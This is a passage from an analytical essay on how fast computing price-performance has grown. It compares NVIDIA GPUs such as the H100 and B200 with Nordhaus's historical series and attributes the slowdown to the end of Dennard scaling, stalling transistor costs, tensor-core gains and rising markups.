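3. **Cost per second.** Nordhaus's capital charge of 20 percent comes to $3,250 a year. Spread over 7.2 million seconds of use, it is $0.00045 per second.
4. **Operations per dollar.** The H100's peak speed is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^18 of them. For 32-bit operations on ordinary circuits, assuming a peak of 67 trillion per second, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10^17.
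5. **Growth rate.** The gain since 2006 is about 62,000-fold at 16 bits and 4,200-fold at 32 bits. Dividing the natural logarithm of each gain by 19 years gives 58 and 44 percent a year.

Expressed as ordinary annual growth, the two rates are 79 and 55 percent, with doubling times of 1.2 and 1.6 years. The 16-bit rate nearly equals the 61 percent that Nordhaus found for 1995 onward, and the 32-bit rate is higher than his average for 1945 to 1980.

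The two results differ because the H100 is 15 times as fast at 16 bits, where it can use tensor cores, as at 32 bits. Buyers who need full 32-bit numbers don't get that speedup.

### Why the result exceeds the trend within GPUs

A trend fitted to GPUs shows how quickly new GPUs improve on old ones. It cannot show how much a buyer gained by switching from a CPU to a GPU, because the CPU is not in the data. The full gain has two parts:

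total logarithmic rate = rate within GPUs + ln(gain from switching) ÷ years

NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs improved at 37 percent a year at 16 bits, which compounds to about 1,000-fold over 19 years. The calculation from 2006 to 2025 gives 62,000-fold. The switch and any mismatch between the two sets of measurements account for the remaining factor of about 60. That factor adds 21 or 22 points a year over 19 years but would add only 10 over 40 years, because a single jump raises the average less over a longer period unless another follows.

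We should expect some jump because of how the chips work. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, gives two reasons why specialised chips beat general-purpose ones. They apply one instruction to many numbers at once, so they do more arithmetic per memory access. They also use less circuitry and energy on control, such as guessing which instruction a program will need next. AI Impacts tracked GPUs in 2017 because of this cost advantage.

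Grace noticed a possible sign of the jump but couldn't explain it. Although GPUs were improving slowly, many of their prices looked far lower than past trends would have predicted. She suggested that the data might have missed a period of faster growth, or that the conversions between measures might be wrong.

#### Series that follow the cheapest technology

Long-run series of record-setting machines include such jumps because they switch to a better technology when one appears. AI Impacts compared two series that covered the early 2010s. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series appeared to use only CPUs and fell off sharply in its last few years. The Wikipedia list of cheap hardware, a less reliable source, switched to GPUs and kept a fairly even pace.

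*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), a blog post by a technology investor, takes this approach furthest. Its popular chart moves from CPUs to GPUs and then to ASICs, which are chips designed for one kind of work, and shows a 10^21-fold total gain in computation per dollar. That is a logarithmic rate of 38 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.8 years. An earlier version, *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), had Tesla's Dojo chip in the lead.

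The chart shows how new technologies replaced old ones, but it is weak evidence about the recent rate. It includes only the machines on the frontier and leaves out thousands below it, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. The post describes the H100's generation as optimised for 8-bit arithmetic, which few machines earlier in the chart would have used. The chart's last point is a forecast for 2026.

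#### Comparing like with like

Nordhaus's average since 1945, a logarithmic rate of 45 percent, includes the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and microprocessors. A fair comparison for recent years should therefore include the move to GPUs, not just the trend among GPUs. That rate is 44 to 58 percent, which shows no slowdown.

GPUs have clearly improved more slowly than computers did from 1980 to 2006, at 28 to 40 percent compared with 64 percent. A trend within GPUs is a reasonable match for that period because Nordhaus attributes the progress of the last three decades of his series to one underlying technology, microprocessors descended from Intel's first model of 1971.

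Some of the growth after 1980 may also have come from a smaller switch in the kind of computer. In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s and had half the memory, but its computations cost about a twelfth as much. This suggests that his sample was moving from large machines to small, cheap ones. If so, the technology itself improved more slowly than 64 percent a year.

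Coyle and Hampton's combined index covers both CPUs and GPUs but leaves out the jump from one to the other. They set the two series equal in January 2006, so GPUs start with no cost advantage. If a GPU operation cost a tenth as much as a CPU operation that year, and GPUs did half of all computing by 2022, the average cost would have fallen a further 1.8-fold, adding nearly 4 percentage points a year to the index's logarithmic rate.

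*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that strong demand for AI chips is fairly new and that engineers have explored fewer designs for them than for CPUs. Another jump could therefore come from a change of focus like the one that made GPUs more efficient than CPUs, particularly if engineers develop hardware and software together.

### How well the calculation holds up

The first result favors the H100 because it uses the chip's peak speed and counts only the price of the chip. Nordhaus rated the computers of 2006 with benchmarks, priced whole computers, and included operating costs in his 2006 figure. The table corrects for these differences one at a time, with doubling times in brackets.

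| Version | Gain, 16-bit | Logarithmic rate, 16-bit | Gain, 32-bit | Logarithmic rate, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, chip only | 62,000-fold | 58% (1.2 years) | 4,200-fold | 44% (1.6 years) |
| 40 percent of peak speed | 25,000-fold | 53% (1.3 years) | 1,700-fold | 39% (1.8 years) |
| 40 percent of peak, with server | 17,000-fold | 51% (1.4 years) | 1,100-fold | 37% (1.9 years) |
| As above, without operating costs in 2006 | 6,200-fold | 46% (1.5 years) | 420-fold | 32% (2.2 years) |

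The server row adds an assumed half of the chip's price for the rest of the server, for a total of $39,000 per H100. The last row removes operating costs from the 2006 figure, assuming they made up 63 percent of it, the same share as for the 2002 Dell in Nordhaus's earlier appendix. This reduces the calculated price decline more than adding operating costs to the 2025 figure would. At an assumed 700 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds only about 3 percent to the H100's capital cost.

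In the least favorable version, the switch to GPUs accounts for a factor of about 6 at 16 bits, instead of 60. The resulting rate is still faster than the trend within GPUs and about equal to Nordhaus's average since 1945.

Nordhaus's remarks on supercomputers allow a check without a capital charge or operating costs. A supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. He says this was 34 times as much as for a 2004 Dell personal computer, so the Dell cost about $880 per billion FLOP/s. An H100 costs 2.6 cents per billion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 39 cents at 32 bits. After inflation, the price fell over 21 years at logarithmic rates of 52 percent a year at 16 bits and 39 percent at 32 bits, both within the table's range.

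#### The conversion from computations to operations

The check probably depends on the same conversion of 475 computations to one floating-point operation, which is the least reliable step. The Dell that Ray Fair timed for Nordhaus averaged about 2.9 billion additions and multiplications per second, but applying the conversion to Nordhaus's index gives only 0.9 billion for the same machine.

If the measured speed is right, the computers of 2006 were about three times as fast at arithmetic as the calculation assumes, and the 16-bit rate would be 52 percent instead of 58. Peak speed is the fairer measure for the H100 in this case, because Fair's program did nothing but arithmetic. But his test used short numbers, so it may overstate the Dell's floating-point speed.

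#### Dates, hours and other chips

Nordhaus's capital charge suits an office computer that runs for 2,000 hours a year and depreciates slowly. An H100 that runs all year operates for 4.4 times as many hours, and accounting for this would raise the growth rate by 8 percentage points. The H100 probably also loses value faster. Raising the yearly charge from 20 to 40 percent of the price to reflect that would lower the growth rate by about 4 percentage points.

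The end date matters about as much, because the H100 was no longer a new design in 2025. Using its 2023 price of $30,000, the 16-bit rate over the 17 years to 2023 is 64 percent, the same as Nordhaus's rate for 1980 to 2006. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices the newer B200 at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a rate of 60 percent to 2025.

AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card from 2023, has a peak speed of 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 31 times as much per dollar as the H100. For this card, the same method gives a logarithmic rate of 69 percent from 2006 to 2023, or 61 percent if the price includes an $800 computer to run it. The H100's lower 32-bit rate therefore reflects what datacenter buyers mainly pay for (tensor cores, memory and fast links) more than how cheap 32-bit arithmetic has become.

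### Are GPUs too specialised for the comparison?

A critic could object that a GPU and a personal computer do different jobs. The personal computers in Nordhaus's series ran almost any program, while GPUs are fast only when a task splits into many similar calculations. A program that has to finish one step before starting the next gains little from a GPU.

The newest AI chips are often even more restricted. According to *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), GPUs are the most flexible of the main types of highly parallel accelerator. Some rival designs need the model's weights and code loaded in advance. A program's core routines may have to be redesigned and recompiled for such a chip, though the program often then runs faster than on a GPU.

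Nordhaus had similar reservations about supercomputers. The fastest one improved 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, but he suspected that its makers had tuned it to the benchmark, and he noted that supercomputers were less versatile than personal computers. He discussed them separately from his main results. The same standard would rule out adding an H100 to his series.

The objection is right about computing as a whole but weaker for AI. People who run offices or databases have mostly had to rely on the slow progress of CPUs since 2005, and cheaper matrix multiplication doesn't change that. But a developer training a neural network in 2006 would typically have used a CPU, and the same arithmetic now runs on a GPU, so that developer received the whole gain.

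The historical record also includes narrow machines, such as calculators that could only add. Computers later replaced those machines completely, whereas GPUs still work alongside CPUs. The calculation from 2006 to 2025 is therefore best read as a price trend for highly parallel arithmetic, not for computing in general.

### How certain is the ranking?

A price error changes the estimated rate much less over a long period than over a short one. If an H100's price were wrong by a factor of two, the rate from 2006 to 2025 would change by less than 4 percentage points. Across the reported price range of $20,000 to $40,000, the 16-bit rate varies only from 56 to 60 percent. Over the eleven quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a twofold error in the relative price of old and new chips would change the rate by about 25 percentage points.

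The estimate for 2023 to 2025 depends too much on the choice of quarters to show which historical period AI chips resemble. The fitted rate can fall below the average for 1850 to 2006 or match Nordhaus's rate after 1995.

The longer GPU series are more stable, although some launch prices are missing. The historical rates are also imprecise. In Nordhaus's regression, the changes in slope from 1945 onward have standard errors of 7 to 11 points. The 32-bit GPU trend differs from the 1945 to 1980 average by a similar amount, so the data cannot reliably show which was faster.

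The gap between GPUs and the computers of 1980 to 2006 is much larger, at 24 to 36 percentage points, and price errors alone are unlikely to explain it. For the 16-bit trend for NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs to reach 64 percent, the data would have to overstate the growth in their prices over 18 years by a factor of about 130. GPUs' lead over CPUs since 2015 is less certain, because it disappears after 2017 with Coyle and Hampton's alternative dates.

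## Why do chips no longer improve as they did in the 1990s?

GPUs have improved 24 to 36 percentage points a year more slowly than the computers of 1980 to 2006, in logarithmic terms. Much of that gap arose because shrinking transistors now brings smaller gains. Until the early 2000s, shrinking a transistor made it cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Today a new manufacturing generation still fits more transistors on a chip, but each one is only slightly faster and costs nearly as much as before.

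### How shrinking made chips faster

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that carries out one step of logic, and it uses energy each time it switches. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a chip's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the formula for the power that each unit of chip area uses:

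power density = gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a gate has to move for each volt. It falls by κ because smaller gates have shorter wires. The number of gates per unit area rises by κ², each gate switches κ times as fast, and the square of the voltage falls by κ². The changes cancel out:

κ² × (1 ÷ κ) × κ × (1 ÷ κ²) = 1

κ was typically about 1.4 per generation, which halves the area of a gate. The table applies this to a hypothetical chip, first with the voltage falling as Dennard proposed and then with the voltage fixed.

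| | Old chip | New chip, lower voltage | New chip, same voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 50 million | 98 million | 98 million |
| Clock rate | 1.0 GHz | 1.4 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
| Voltage | 1.5 V | 1.07 V | 1.5 V |
| Energy per switch (old chip = 1) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power | 40 W | 40 W | 78 W |

At the lower voltage, the new chip can do up to 2.7 times as much work for the same power and roughly the same manufacturing cost. If the voltage stays fixed, the chip produces almost twice as much heat in the same area. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame show that a fixed voltage would allow the clock rate to rise by a factor of κ² instead of κ, but power density would then rise by a factor of κ³, or 2.7.

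### Why voltage and clock speed stopped

A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why this leakage limits Dennard's method. The heat energy of electrons depends on temperature, not transistor size, so leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

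In one of their examples, raising the threshold by 160 millivolts cuts leakage about a hundredfold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. A single generation of scaling would divide a threshold of 300 millivolts by 1.4, lowering it by 86 millivolts and multiplying the leakage about twelvefold. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage well above it, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close.

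Supply voltages had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, staying at about 10 volts per micrometre. If that had continued, the 45-nanometre (nm) chips Intel introduced in 2007 would have run on 0.45 volts. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt. At 1 volt, each transistor switch takes about five times as much energy as it would at 0.45 volts, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage.

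The same post describes a second limit, on how thin the insulating layer under the gate can be. The layer leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick. In 2007, manufacturers switched to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker. This solved the insulation problem but did not remove the limit on voltage.

Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard scaling could support. Horowitz and colleagues find that processor clocks about doubled with each generation, although gates became only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers gained the rest by having processors do less work in each clock cycle, for example by splitting instructions into more stages. This helped raise power density 30-fold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. By 2005, designers could no longer accept the extra heat, and clock speeds levelled off at around 3 gigahertz. The Shape of Code dates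 the end of the rise to 2007, slightly later than the usual estimates of 2004 to 2006.

#### The pace of shrinking did not change

Pillai's record of when Intel adopted each new generation of manufacturing equipment offers a test of this explanation. Intel moved to smaller transistors four times between 1971 and 1989, or once every four and a half years. It did so nine times between 1989 and 2007, or once every two years, and it kept up that pace after 2001. Yet the growth rate of processor performance fell by more than half after 2000.

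Pillai concludes that chips improved quickly in the 1990s because equipment makers innovated faster, and that progress later slowed because chip designers got less out of each new generation. When heat ruled out Intel's established design approach, manufacturers began putting several cores on each chip, which made poorer use of the additional transistors. The 1990s were therefore unusual even for the chip industry, because transistors were shrinking rapidly and designers could take full advantage of it.

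### Do transistors still get cheaper?

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. They name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, though recent names don't match any dimension of the transistor. If a new generation doubles the number of transistors on a wafer but raises the wafer's price by half, the cost of each transistor falls by a quarter.

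Manufacturers rarely publish wafer prices, so every series depends on estimates. The website Live in the Future combines industry estimates with published transistor densities for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips:

| Generation | First production | Wafer price | Million transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 | $11.30 |
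| 40 nm | 2009 | $2,600 | 8.5 | $4.32 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 28.9 | $2.25 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91.2 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171.3 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 291.8 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 358.5 | $1.18 |

In these figures, the cost per transistor fell 18 percent a year from 2004 until the 28 nm generation in 2011, and 9 percent a year from then until 2022. The calculation assumes that every transistor works and that designers pack them as tightly as the process allows, so it gives a lower limit on actual costs.

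#### The dispute over 28 nanometres

Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued in a Design & Reuse article (2014) that beyond 28 nm, engineers could keep making transistors smaller but not cheaper, and that many chips would cost more if their makers moved to a newer process.

Greg Yeric of ARM Research objected that all the charts of rising costs trace back to a single report by the consultancy IBS, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. The report relied on a model because manufacturers disclose so little. Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling on schedule.

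Milind Shah of Google gave the claim new support at a 2023 engineering conference. According to Or-Bach, he found that the cost per transistor had stayed flat in every generation since 28 nm, instead of falling by 30 percent each time. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the same work showed the cost of 100 million gates rising since 2012.

Much of the disagreement arises because the same process increases density more for some chips than for others. SemiAnalysis estimated that the best version of TSMC's 3 nm process would reduce the cost per transistor by about 15 percent, the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years. That estimate assumes 56 percent more transistors per unit area, which implies a wafer cost increase of about 33 percent. Most designs would gain only about 30 percent in density, so at the same wafer price their cost per transistor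 would rise by 2 percent.

#### Prices at 3 and 2 nanometres

The increase at 2 nm in the table also depends on the price and density estimates used. TrendForce, a market research company, reports two sets of price estimates. Both put 2 nm wafers at about $30,000, but one puts 3 nm wafers at about $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000. With a 3 nm price of $26,000, the cost per transistor falls 6 percent at 2 nm instead of rising 22 percent. But All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives a lower density for 2 nm, 313 million transistors per square millimetre. With that density and the $20,000 price for 3 nm, the cost per transistor rises 40 percent.

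More recent reports support the higher 3 nm price. According to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, a Chinese-language article from August 2026, a 2 nm wafer starts at $30,000, 10 to 20 percent more than a 3 nm wafer. TSMC had raised the price of some 3 nm production by up to 15 percent for the second half of 2026 and planned further increases of 5 to 10 percent by early 2027.

These increases partly reflect a shortage. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that TSMC could not meet demand for 3 nm wafers even at 160,000 to 175,000 a month. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) cited a TrendForce forecast that wafer prices across the industry would rise another 5 to 20 percent in 2027.

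Manufacturing costs have risen too. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that the cost of a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month rose from about $16 billion at 5 nm to $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm. One reason is that manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment, because the newest transistors have a different structure.

#### Large AI chips

AI chips are large, so a speck of dust is more likely to ruin one, and more space is wasted at the edge of the round wafer. For NVIDIA's B200, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000, two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 800 square millimetres each, and a yield of about 60 percent. Roughly 64 dies fit on a wafer and about 38 work, so each pair costs about $900. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, which makes the cost about $4.30 per billion. That is more than three times the table's figure for 5 nm,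 the family that includes the B200's process.

Bajarin gets a similar $5.40 for a large AI die at 5 nm and expects about $11 at A16, the generation after 2 nm. The predicted increase is more reliable than the exact figures, which depend on assumptions about yield and density. If the increase is real, transistors for AI chips are becoming more expensive for the first time since the industry began.

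### What replaced clock speed

Once clock speeds stalled, designers had to get more work out of each cycle, most simply by running more circuits at once. Horowitz and colleagues point out that two units at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed while using less power, because slower circuits can run on a lower voltage. Running circuits in parallel only helps with work that divides into independent parts, as matrix multiplication does.

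#### How tensor cores save work

Before a chip can add two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally estimates that a typical CPU uses 250 picojoules on an instruction, even when the arithmetic is a 16-bit addition that needs only 0.032 picojoules. A GPU's overhead is lower, at about 30 picojoules.

A tensor core spreads that overhead over many calculations. The table uses Dally's figures for an older 45 nm process.

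| GPU instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four-part multiply-add | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

Dally gives percentages of 2,000, 500, 22 and 16. The first two measure overhead relative to arithmetic, but the last two are only correct as shares of the total, so the table uses shares of the total throughout.

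The first tensor cores did 64 multiply-adds with one matrix instruction, which used 140 picojoules. Doing them one at a time, at 31.5 picojoules each, would take about 2,000 picojoules, or about 14 times as much energy. Since a chip can only dissipate so much heat, using less energy per operation allows it to do more arithmetic per second.

### Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's gains

Dally has published two versions of a breakdown of these improvements. The first covers the decade from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. The second, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), extends it by two years to the B200.

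| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Equivalent logarithmic growth per year | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 28% | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 9% | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% | 2 |
| Larger total die area | – | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 69% | 4,800 |

The factors match the speeds on the same slides. The K20X performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, the H100 4,000 trillion and the B200 20,000 trillion, so the H100 was 1,015 times as fast as the K20X and the B200 was 5,076 times as fast as the K20X.

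Speed per chip therefore grew 69 percent a year in logarithmic terms, as fast as computers improved per dollar in the 1990s. But NVIDIA's prices rose too, and only 9 of the 69 percentage points came from the process improvements that had once driven most progress. Power per chip must also have risen about fourfold, because Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency to 2024 at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed.

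The small figure for manufacturing is somewhat uncertain, because Dally's slides do not explain how he separated the factors. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase that smaller transistors made possible. The factor of 2.5 makes sense as the improvement in energy per operation, which limits how many transistors can work at once. But NVIDIA could not have built so many tensor cores without the extra transistors, so part of the gain that Dally attributes to complex instructions also depended on manufacturing.

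### Which gains can engineers repeat?

Shorter number formats contributed the most, but few bits are left to remove. The gain from complex instructions is even closer to being used up. In Dally's table, overhead takes 21 percent of the energy of a 16-bit matrix instruction, so removing all of it would allow only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic for the same energy, far less than the original 14-fold saving.

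Die size has reached a physical limit. Lithography machines project a chip's pattern through a mask, and the largest pattern they can project at once is about 860 square millimetres. NVIDIA responded with Blackwell by joining two dies through a fast link, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Earlier NVIDIA products such as the K80 also had two dies on one board, but the connection between them was much slower.

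Engineers can add more dies to a chip, but this does little to improve price-performance because twice the silicon costs about twice as much. Joining the dies is also expensive. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that each chip costs $1,100 to package and another $1,000 in losses from failed packages, compared with $900 for the logic dies.

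Manufacturing will still improve chips, though by less with each generation. In the forum post *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, Chen notes that a full generation traditionally doubled density, and that TSMC has fallen short of this since 5 nm. According to figures from Live in the Future, density rose 1.9-fold at 5 nm, 1.7-fold at 3 nm and 1.2-fold at 2 nm.

### The case for continued gains

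Dally is more optimistic, and in 2024 he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient again. The potential is clearest in data movement. In his 2023 figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, while reading it from a small memory on the chip takes 5 and multiplying it by another number takes 3.7. Stacking memory closer to the arithmetic circuits could save much of the energy used to read external memory.

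He also proposes storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. With 4 bits, the worst rounding error is then 9 percent, compared with 33 percent for integers. This improvement could let developers use 4-bit arithmetic for more of their work, even if formats cannot get much shorter.

An experimental NVIDIA chip suggests how far such techniques might go. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each watt, about ten times as many as an H100 performs at 8 bits. However, it reached this efficiency at its lowest voltage, where its clock runs at 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 megahertz at high voltage. Matching the high-voltage speed would take about twelve times as much silicon, so running at low voltage saves electricity but could raise the purchase price per operation.

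#### Rack-scale systems

Since 2024, NVIDIA has also treated a rack as one machine. The GB200 system connects 72 GPUs so that each can exchange data with any other at high speed, whereas earlier servers usually connected eight. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times the H100's speed for running trained models, although each chip's peak speed rose only fivefold, including the gain from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. If the claim holds for real workloads, the remaining factor of six comes from faster links and better software.

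This progress does not appear in the studies of peak speed per dollar. NVIDIA rates the rack at 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, exactly 72 times the speed of a single B200. The rack reduces the time chips spend waiting, which raises the share of peak speed they achieve, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent.

#### New formats and custom chips

The GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic shows that designers can still find gains without a new manufacturing process. They made room for it partly by removing most of the 64-bit circuits, which they can do only once.

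Companies are also investing in more specialised chips. According to 董's August 2026 article, Samsung will manufacture a new NVIDIA processor for running trained models. TechSpot reports that Alchip, a Taiwanese company that helps customers design their own chips, expects about $1 billion from a new US customer in 2027, in addition to rising shipments of a 3 nm AI accelerator.

Custom chips may well lower prices by giving buyers an alternative to NVIDIA. They are less likely to produce another technical jump like the move from CPUs to GPUs, since most of them already devote their silicon to matrix multiplication and face the same limits on voltage, density and number formats. Chips that work for only one kind of model could bring larger gains, but their owners might have to replace them when models change.

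### How much of the gap do these causes explain?

In the 1990s, each two-year generation roughly doubled both the number of transistors per dollar and the clock rate. In logarithmic terms, each doubling adds about 35 percentage points a year, and the two together add 69. This total is an upper limit, because doubling the transistors rarely doubled a processor's speed, but it falls within the range of 61 to 74 percent that Nordhaus finds for 1985 to 2006.

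The price-performance of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs grew 37 percent a year at 16-bit precision, or about 24 percent without the one-time gain from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. The 24 percent rate is 40 percentage points below the average for 1980 to 2006.

The end of rising clock speeds accounts for up to 35 of those 40 points. Pillai's data suggest a lower figure, because processor performance growth fell by only about 20 points after 2000 while transistors kept shrinking at the same pace. The slower fall in transistor costs adds roughly 10 points, assuming costs fell as fast in the 1990s as Live in the Future's figures show for the period before 28 nm. Together the two causes explain 30 to 45 points, or three quarters to all of the gap. Tensor cores and 16-bit hardware then offset about a third of the slowdown.

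The estimate for clock speeds is more reliable than the one for transistor costs. Transistor costs affect what buyers pay only to the extent that chip prices follow manufacturing costs. The logic silicon in a B200 costs $900, about 2 percent of the chip's $40,000 price.

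## How much of the gap comes from prices rather than technology?

Logic silicon makes up only 2 to 3 percent of a B200's price, so most of what buyers pay goes to other parts of the chip and to NVIDIA's markup. The markup is the selling price divided by the production cost:

performance per dollar = performance ÷ (production cost × markup)

In logarithmic rates, the terms add and subtract:

growth in performance per dollar = growth in performance − growth in production cost − growth in markup

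The last two terms together are the growth in price. For NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, 16-bit performance per dollar grew 27 percentage points a year more slowly than performance per dollar did for computers from 1980 to 2006. A rising markup probably accounts for about 4 of those points, and at most about 10.

### Faster chips at higher prices

GPU speed has grown about as fast as processor speed did in the 1990s. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year across NVIDIA's datacenter range, and 69 percent a year for the most powerful chip of each year. They put the 69 percent rate slightly below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. By the benchmark scores that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used, the speed of Intel's chips grew 60 percent a year in the 1990s, which would put GPUs level or slightly ahead.

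Launch prices rose 15 percent a year across NVIDIA's range and 23 percent a year for the most powerful chips, while the real price of a computer fell in the 1990s. Subtracting Intel's speed growth from Nordhaus's estimate of growth in performance per dollar gives a rough idea of how fast that price fell. The table uses logarithmic rates and constant dollars, assuming 2.5 percent inflation for the GPUs.

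| | Growth in speed | Growth in real price | Growth in speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in the 1990s | 47% | −14 to −27% | 61–74% |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 48% | 11% | 37% |
| Most powerful NVIDIA GPU of each year, 16-bit | 52% | 18% | 34% |

The first row combines the speed of Intel's chips with the price of whole computers, so its price figure is only approximate. Even so, nearly all of the difference between the two eras is in the price column.

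GPUs contain more hardware than they used to, so higher prices do not necessarily mean higher markups. Blackwell's second die, for example, raised speed and cost. The power rating of NVIDIA's best chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find that the B300 costs almost five times as much as the top server processors from Intel and AMD and uses two to three times as much power.

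Designers could no longer raise clock speeds, so they kept performance growing partly by adding silicon, memory and power, all of which cost money. To that extent, rising prices result from the technical slowdown and are not a separate cause of the gap. Only the markup is purely a matter of pricing, and estimating it requires knowing production costs.

### What a chip costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, including $2,900 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). gentic.news reports the estimate's range as $5,700 to $7,300 and the chip's selling price as $30,000 to $40,000.

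SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that NVIDIA's gross margin (the share of the selling price left after production costs) on the H100 exceeded 85 percent. At that year's price of $28,000, this implies that the chip cost less than $4,200 to make. The table compares Epoch AI's cost breakdown for the B200 with a rough calculation for the H100, which applies the B200's unit costs to one die and 80 gigabytes of memory and assumes that packaging costs half as much as for the B200.

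| | H100 (rough calculation) | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $450 | $900 |
| HBM | $1,200 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $550 | $1,100 |
| Losses from failed packages | $400 | $1,000 |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | $500 | $500 |
| **Total** | **$3,100** | **$6,400** |
| Selling price | $28,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Markup | about 9 | 4.7–6.3 |

The memory figure for the B200 is based on 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte. Losses are large because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it. If one package in five fails, the cost of silicon and memory per working B200 rises from $3,800 to $4,750.

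The cost of packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish what it charges. Epoch AI starts from TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, estimates NVIDIA's share of it, and divides that by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. An error here would not change the markup much, since doubling the packaging cost would only lower the markup on a $35,000 B200 from 5.5 to 4.7.

The markup calculated from NVIDIA's accounts is lower than these estimates. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, which gives a markup of 4.0, using 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin). Epoch AI attributes the difference to boards and larger systems, which bring in most Blackwell revenue and probably have lower margins than the chip alone.

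Neither measure includes the cost of designing chips and writing software for them, which is small relative to sales. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in that quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion, and its operating profit was 67 percent of revenue.

### Have markups risen?

A constant markup, even a high one, makes computing more expensive but does not slow the decline in its price. If production cost per unit of performance halves every two years and NVIDIA always charges 5.5 times that cost, the price per unit of performance also halves every two years. Selling at cost would give buyers 5.5 times as much performance per dollar, or four to five years of progress at the 16-bit rate. After that, performance per dollar would grow at the same rate as before.

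A markup slows the trend only if it rises, and the present markup limits how much it can have risen. NVIDIA does not publish the cost of its early datacenter chips, so the table uses several starting markups, all ending at 5.5.

| Markup in 2007 | Equivalent gross margin | Reduction in annual growth to 2025 | Share of the 27-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 9.5 points | 35% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 4.4 points | 16% |
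| 4.0 | 75% | 1.8 points | 7% |
| 5.5 | 82% | 0 | 0 |

The first row is an upper limit because it assumes that NVIDIA originally sold its chips at cost. A starting markup of about 2.5 seems more realistic for a company that did not yet have today's pricing power, but this is a guess. With that markup, about 9 of the 14 percentage points of annual growth in launch prices would have come from production costs and the rest from the rising markup.

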